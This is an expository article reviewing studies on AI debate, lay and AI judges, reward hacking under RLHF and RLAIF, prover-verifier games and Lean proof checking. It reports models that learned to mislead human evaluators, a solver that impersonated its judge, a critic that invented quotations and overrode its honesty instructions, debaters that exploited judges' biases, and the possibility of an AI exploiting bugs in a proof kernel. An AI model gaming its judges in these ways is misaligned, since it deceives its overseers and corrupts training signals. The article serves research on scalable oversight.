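Later experiments used factual claims, where the debaters' only advantage was greater knowledge. Kenton and colleagues had found in 2024 that when debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently improve on the judge answering directly, though their judges were AI models. In 2025 Rahman and colleagues had human judges, some with mainstream views and some sceptical, assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate helped the judges, but many people have firm opinions on these subjects, so the results may not carry over to questions new to the judge.

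Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics for their study, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. They recruited English speakers online and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Each participant chose first between two general statements and then between two specific ones. For example, one general pair was that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. One specific pair was that the United States held back an existing market in the 1970s by banning supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

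Next, some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy of the model as a consultant. Then everyone answered again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
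| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |

The debate group happened to start below 50%, but its improvement was probably more than a drift back towards chance, because 35% of the people who started with the wrong answer switched after the debate, compared with 11% of those who started with the right one. In the consultancy group, the figures were 41% and 44%. The consultant persuaded many people, but about as often of the false statement as of the true one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

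The groups are small, so the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance. The pattern of switches is better evidence that debate helped. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right, which is not significantly better than guessing.

### What the judges believed beforehand

In each experiment, about half of the participants held the true general belief and half the false one. The groups were already fairly even, and Carro and colleagues dropped some responses at random to balance them further. They wrote the specific questions so that someone with the false general belief would tend to pick the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one.

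The average therefore depends on the mixture. If the same rates held for other groups, the results would be as follows.

| Share of judges with the true general belief | Right before | Right after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 47% | 23 |
| 50% | 41% | 57% | 16 |
| 90% | 58% | 68% | 10 |

The reported gain of about 16 points therefore applies to an evenly divided audience. The gain would be larger for people with a widespread misconception and smaller for those who are mostly right already. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own, so the table is only a rough guide. Even after the debate, the judges who most needed help were wrong more often than right.

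The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them. One of the "true" general statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed person might reject that as exaggerated, and the researchers would then count that person as misinformed.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had already given their answers into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The members never met. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted vote was the most accurate method in the study, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72.

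Voting helps when the individual judges are right more often than not. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three judges vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, the majority will be right only 41% of the time. The results from real groups were similar. After the debate, the majority verdict was right 83% of the time in groups where most members held the true general belief, and 42% of the time in groups where most held the false one. As with pooled judgements of pictures, voting does not correct a mistake that most members share.

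In another experiment, discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after discussing it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, although their confidence rose. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this could be chance.

People's confidence was still somewhat useful for judging whether their verdicts were right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of the verdicts people gave straight after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A user could act on a debate if it left them fairly sure and ask an expert otherwise.

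### Debaters who play on the judge's biases

The debaters in that study did not try to exploit the judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a debater does. Language models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had suspected. Both debaters knew the whole story and had instructions not to invent facts, while the judges saw only the debate.

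In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer without changing the case, filling them with legal and forensic jargon, basing them on a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to facts from the opening statement to frame everything else. The side they rewrote could be the one accusing the real culprit or the one accusing the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

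| Whose arguments were manipulated | People | Share who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The first speaker's | 148 | 66.9% |
| Nobody's | 72 | 70.8% |
| The second speaker's | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues report that manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between 66.9% and 49.7%, so switching the manipulation from one debater to the other would change about 17 verdicts in 100. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study had too few judges to establish an effect for any one of them.

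The untouched debates, in the middle row of the table, don't fall between the other two groups as one would expect. Compared with them, manipulation gained the first speaker nothing and the second speaker 21 points. Only 72 people judged the four untouched debates, so this may be noise. The study therefore measures the effect of moving a manipulation from one side to the other much better than the effect of adding one.

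The researchers had also screened the manipulations by showing each rewritten debate to six language models. They kept a rewrite only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none moved the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. A debater who wrote at greater length without this testing would probably gain less than 8.6 points. But a model trained to win debates would get feedback on thousands of attempts and could find techniques that work far better than these, so its gain may be larger.

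Judges were bad at noticing manipulation. Asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an untouched one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers of manipulated debates. Knowing about the technique did not protect them.

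Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. They take this as a sign that people favour the first speaker. However, each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Average accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories, so differences in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

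Among judges who explained their verdict in the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The physical evidence was the marks the culprit's high heels had left in the carpet. Many of the other judges focused on the innocent colonel's large coat pockets, where he could have hidden the necklace.

### Why one study looks hopeful and the other does not

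Both studies appeared in October 2026, and their measurements don't conflict, though their titles seem to. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues never asked for a verdict before the debate, so nobody can tell whether reading it helped their judges. A debate could easily improve people's answers on average and still be open to manipulation.

A bigger worry is that manipulation could cancel out the judges' small advantage over chance. After a debate, the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were 7.6 points more accurate than a coin toss. A manipulation with an 8.6-point effect would erase that advantage if it always favoured the wrong side, though the comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different tasks. A jury would not help much against a manipulation that works on most people.

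The studies' findings on judges' confidence differ. In the detective study, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater. A user who acts on a debate only when confident in the verdict is therefore relying on the debaters not to have distorted that confidence.

The kind of dispute probably matters too. If a debater denies that supersonic airliners ever existed, the opponent can answer that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The detective debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, so they mostly argued about what those facts meant. That left fewer lies to expose, and the judges were right only about half the time, even in the untouched debates.

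The dispute could not end in either study the way Irving and colleagues had in mind. The debates had a fixed number of turns, and the judges could not look up a date or read the original story, so they had to decide which account sounded better. Khan's judges did far better, and their debates were much closer to the ideal because a genuine quotation is a small fact that anyone can rely on. The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues fit this explanation, since quotations from web pages helped people more than the AI's reasoning did. Nobody has yet tested it directly by running the same debates with and without a fact that the judge can check.

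### Debate against simply believing the model

No experiment has yet shown that laypeople who judge a debate are right more often than they would be if they simply believed a current model. Carro and colleagues gave five commercial models the same questions as their human judges, but without a debate, and the models were right between 85% and 93% of the time. A participant who believed any one of these models would have been right more often than the individual judges, the best jury and the most confident verdicts.

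Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A layperson then reads a debate on each question and sides with the debater who seems right. If the layperson's verdicts are right 57.6% of the time, both when the model is right and when it is wrong, they will correct about 6 of the model's 10 mistakes and reject about 38 of its 90 right answers.

This is partly because researchers need test questions with known answers, and models have usually learned those answers already. Debate is meant to help with questions where nobody can simply trust the model. Based on figures from Carro and colleagues, going with the debate would be more accurate than trusting the model only where the model is right less than about 58% of the time, or 65% with a jury. But on questions that hard, the debater with the right answer may not know the facts needed to win, as the NYU researchers found when they moved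 on to more difficult code.

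## Training models with judges who know less than they do

A judge's error rates affect what a model learns during training. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model learns to give more answers like it.

### What a mistaken verdict rewards

Suppose a share p of a model's answers are right. The judge accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises its chance of acceptance,

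P(accept) = pt + (1 − p)f.

For a judge who never errs, t is 1 and f is 0, so the formula reduces to p and the model can gain only by being right more often. If the judge makes errors, the model can also gain by making its right answers easier to recognise, which raises t, or its wrong answers more convincing, which raises f.

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and a judge accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. One more percentage point of accuracy then raises the chance of acceptance by t − f points, and raising f by one point raises it by 1 − p points. In the invented example of 100 answers, the layperson accepted 85 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, while the expert accepted 89 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones. Judges with those error rates would reward a model as follows.

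| Judge | Share of answers that are right | Gain from one more point of accuracy | Gain from one more point on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Expert | 50% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Layperson | 90% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Layperson | 50% | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Whether the model is usually right or right only half the time, the expert rewards accuracy more than convincing mistakes. The layperson rewards accuracy only slightly more in the first case, and in the second rewards convincing mistakes about three and a half times as much as accuracy. What the model learns also depends on which is easier to learn. A confident tone may work on every question, while a new mathematical technique works on only a few.

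Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

### People who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether this happens to human evaluators. It distinguishes three rewards. R* is whether the answer is right, R_human is the verdict of a person with limited time, and R_train is an automatic imitation of that verdict, which developers use because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. A trick that works only on R_train does limited harm, because people can see that the output is bad and reject it. The researchers wanted to know whether the tricks would also work on people.

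One model learned to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In one version, R_train imitated verdicts people had given on similar arguments in the earlier study by Khan and colleagues. In another, it imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. A second model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators tend to try two or three simple tests.

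People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
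|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The middle columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so a company that measured progress by human approval would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

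The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on R* instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

After training, the story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, with fewer self-contained parts and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. Yet it passed every test the evaluator had written, while the earlier program tended to fail on the first try.

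The students knew Python and the freelancers could read the stories, so none of these evaluators were laypeople in the usual sense. Their disadvantage was a lack of time. People who can't read code at all would presumably do no better, but the study did not include them.

### A dispute over the evidence

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on it, but when they reran the training, the story model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred words. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. R_train did not see the story at all, so it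 could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

They reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

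Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They found a milder form of the same problem in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They agree that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but think the study exaggerates the effect. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation and that they had designed the reward that way.

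That reply is reasonable for R_train, since a reward computed without the story resembles a rater who can't check the answer. It is less convincing for the model. The verification gap is most worrying when a model can determine the answer and its judge can't, but here neither could, so training could improve little except persuasion. The rerun shows that training can reward correct answers when the model can find them and the judge can see the evidence. Neither version of the story task shows what happens when the model can determine the answer but the judge can't.

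The programming task comes closer, because the model saw most problems in full and the reward checked only the easiest cases. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the most relevant of the three results. People accepted more wrong answers in all three settings, and the dispute is over how often normal training would have that effect.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and it did not change during training. The table shows results for the smaller model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 200 problems it had not trained on.

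| Judge and its size in parameters | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 88% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

After training with the weakest judge, the model gave almost no correct answers, but the judge approved nearly all the answers it gave. Every judge in the table is larger than the model it judged, so even a stronger judge can be fooled.

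Wang also trained both models with an answer key as the reward. The larger one improved by about five percentage points. The smaller one showed no detectable gain and finished at 32%, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve, though they probably caused its collapse to 9% and 2%.

The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were often fluent. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and every step is correct except the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it, although anyone with a calculator could have caught the error.

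### Prover-verifier games

The acceptance formula also suggests a better outcome, in which the model gains by making right answers easier to recognise. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to produce this outcome in an OpenAI study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use *legibility* to mean how easily a reader can check a solution and spot any errors.

They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without such training's safeguards, rewarding it only for reaching the right answer to school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution could reliably tell whether the original model's solutions were correct, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

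The researchers then replaced this with a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover should write a correct solution when instructed to be helpful and an incorrect one when instructed to be sneaky, and in both cases the solution should convince the verifier.

Each round starts with the verifier. The researchers train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each and an answer key. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

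cv if v is above zero, and −1 otherwise,

where c is +1 if the solution fits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore does best with a convincing right answer and is penalised for a convincing wrong one. For the sneaky prover it is the other way round.

By the end of the round, the sneaky prover is usually writing solutions with mistakes that the verifier misses. The researchers add these solutions to the training material, train a new verifier on all of it, and start another round. The verifier gets harder to fool, so the sneaky prover takes longer to find a mistake it will miss. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a stricter verifier can recognise as correct.

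Over the rounds, human contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation.

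The game also produces a prover skilled at deception. In a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, contractors found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to catch in later rounds. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single wrong equation in otherwise sound work. Developers could use such solutions to train critics, but they would have to prevent users from getting answers from the model in its sneaky role.

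The game worked when the verifier had between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the two had equal computing power, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself.

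The method also needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is right. For questions that nobody can settle, the researchers can only hope that a model trained on many checkable subjects will still write clearly. They tested only one easy subject, and the contractors probably lacked time more than knowledge. Clearer steps may help a layperson much less when understanding each step requires knowledge of surgery.

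### Debate as a source of rewards

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier sees one solution at a time, and nobody points out its flaws. Debate adds an opponent to point them out, which might lower f without an answer key.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate produces more accurate rewards, but did not train a model on them. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic (another copy of the same model) agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

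The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. They also recorded how often the judge had checked the solution for itself in transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
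|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

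Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critique as a claim to test. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic present and tended to summarise its critique. The study can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

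Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the formula, f fell while t stayed about the same, so the reward for accuracy increased. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, a second consultant defending an answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

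However, the judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic. A developer who accepted the critic's verdicts would have got rewards almost as good. The judge is useful mainly as protection against a critic that is wrong or misleading, but these critics had not been rewarded in training for winning.

### Training the debaters

In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters to win. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote the solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model writing the solutions started slightly below that rate but soon surpassed it.

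In the baseline, one player, Alice, writes a solution. The judge gives eight separate verdicts, and Alice's reward r is the share in her favour. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, criticises the solution before the judge decides, and earns 1 − r. One model learns both roles. In these two versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. In a third version, they used it to set the reward, which showed roughly how well the model could do.

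| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak with debate, while with the judge alone it fell as the reward kept rising. This later divergence matters more because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

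In the baseline, Alice learned crude tricks. She added comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, Alice did not develop these tricks, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to discover tricks. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

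Two simpler methods did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, as human raters usually do in RLHF, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline. Unlike the prover-verifier game, this method did not train the judge on convincing mistakes, though numbered steps may look easy to check.

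### Critics who exploit the judge

Bob can also win without telling the truth. In early experiments with no length limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

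The standard instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved like a Bob instructed to attack. The reward had overridden the instructions. It also had this effect on Alice, but with a helpful result. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore that instruction because correct solutions won more often.

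The researchers also tried a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. Bob then bluffed routinely, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply, though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Letting her reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

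Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited the model's reasoning, so the two results are hard to compare.

Training Bob to tell the truth persuasively was also difficult. He learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could often tell whether a solution was right but struggled to convince a less capable judge.

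### From AI judges to laypeople

Training a model with an automatic judge can make its outputs easier for people to check, but it can also make them more misleading. In Kirchner's study, solutions that a small verifier could check were also easier for human contractors to check. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the two-test reward agreed with human verdicts on programs almost as closely as those verdicts agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and programs written by a model trained on that reward misled people.

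But many of an AI judge's weaknesses differ from a person's. A person would probably notice a solution that pretended to be the judge, and might add up 5, 8 and 28 again. People also respond differently to debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debates that made people more accurate had mixed results with AI judges. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. These models started with far less room to improve than the people did. Still, an experiment with AI judges could easily underestimate or overestimate how much debate would help a layperson.

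The two conditions from the study by Elasky and colleagues are a better guide. In law or surgery, a capable critic would easily meet the first, since it would know far more than a lay judge. The second is much harder to meet. A language model that judges code can work through the program itself, but most laypeople can't. The people who spent twenty minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers show that willingness to check is not enough. Lay judges who have nothing they can check would have to take the critique on trust, like the two AI judges that gained nothing from debate.

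Some of the critic's tricks would be easy to block. A layperson can't judge whether Bob's objection to a proof is sound, but simple software can check whether the words he attributes to Alice appear in her solution. If Bob automatically lost the debate for a false quotation, he would have little reason to invent one. He could still quote her accurately and draw the wrong conclusion.

It is also unclear whether laypeople will become worse judges as models improve. Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which would mean that laypeople become worse judges with every new generation even if their own abilities stay the same. Wang found some evidence that the judge's own quality matters more than the gap between judge and model. In one comparison chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times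 sooner. Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less deeply. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model is far ahead of its judge.

Both teams that trained debaters used AI judges throughout. Testing whether the results hold for people would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask laypeople to judge, under a time limit, debates from the beginning and end of such training, as Kirchner's team did with its provers. If people did worse on the later debates, that would suggest the debaters had learned tricks that work on people too.

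## Proofs and spot checks that anyone can run

For some claims, instead of deciding which argument in a debate is more convincing, a person can do a calculation that settles the question.

### A counterexample anyone can test

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem since 1939, is false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that he found a counterexample using the AI model Fable, and that it was short enough to fit in a social media post.

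The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant describes how a rule stretches space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, nearby points all have different outputs. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points have the same output, however far apart they are.

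The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the counterexample on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The rule turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this. For the second input, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4.

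The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Working it out by hand takes some calculus, but ordinary algebra software can do it. A person who knows no calculus has to trust the software, but can compare the results of several independent programs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the example with one such program, Isabelle, on the day of the announcement.

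Finding the example was much harder. Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to equal zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

A proof that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, because it must cover every possible rule. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, passed on a message from the mathematician Mel Hochster announcing that a colleague had proved the conjecture for two dimensions. Hochster had spent about 100 hours checking every detail and declared the proof correct, but it had a flaw, according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*. The two-dimensional case is still open.

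Similarly, a reviewer could show the piano teacher a security hole, but not that there were none.

### What a proof assistant does

Claims about every possible case are much easier to check with a proof assistant. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from a short list of basic assumptions, called *axioms*. Lean is the most widely discussed proof assistant.

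One AI-found proof that Lean has checked concerns a conjecture about quantum computing by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial wired to on-off switches. Suppose the dial reads

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. The *influence* of a switch is the average squared change in the reading when someone flips it. Flipping switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01, and switches 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, because each matters only when the other is on.

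Anyone can confirm these figures by trying all 16 settings, but the conjecture covers every dial of this kind whose reading stays between 0 and 1, with any number of switches. According to the conjecture, some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the reading and d is the largest number of switches that work together in one term. No number of examples could prove this. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

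The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. By the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and the proof passed Lean's check. Aaronson (2026) no longer considers himself an expert on his own conjecture. He wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had checked it and human experts had read and understood it.

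Lean's record on AI-written proofs is good so far. In November 2026, Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had needed retraction. He also warned that Lean's kernel has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one. He saw no sign of that here and expected the proof to stand. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces the risk.

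Anyone can in principle run Lean on a published proof, but doing so may take a large computer and some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger had also isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files.

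### When the theorem is not the one in the headline

Lean's official guide warns that Lean can confirm that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but leaves out the condition that the numbers be positive. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

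That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Compare two statements about whole numbers:

∃x ∀y (y ≤ x)

∀y ∃x (y ≤ x)

The first statement means some whole number is at least as large as every other, which is false. The second means that for every whole number there is one at least as large, which is trivially true because x can equal y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a Lean example in which the same swap turns a real theorem about the maximum of a function into a trivial one. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed statements.

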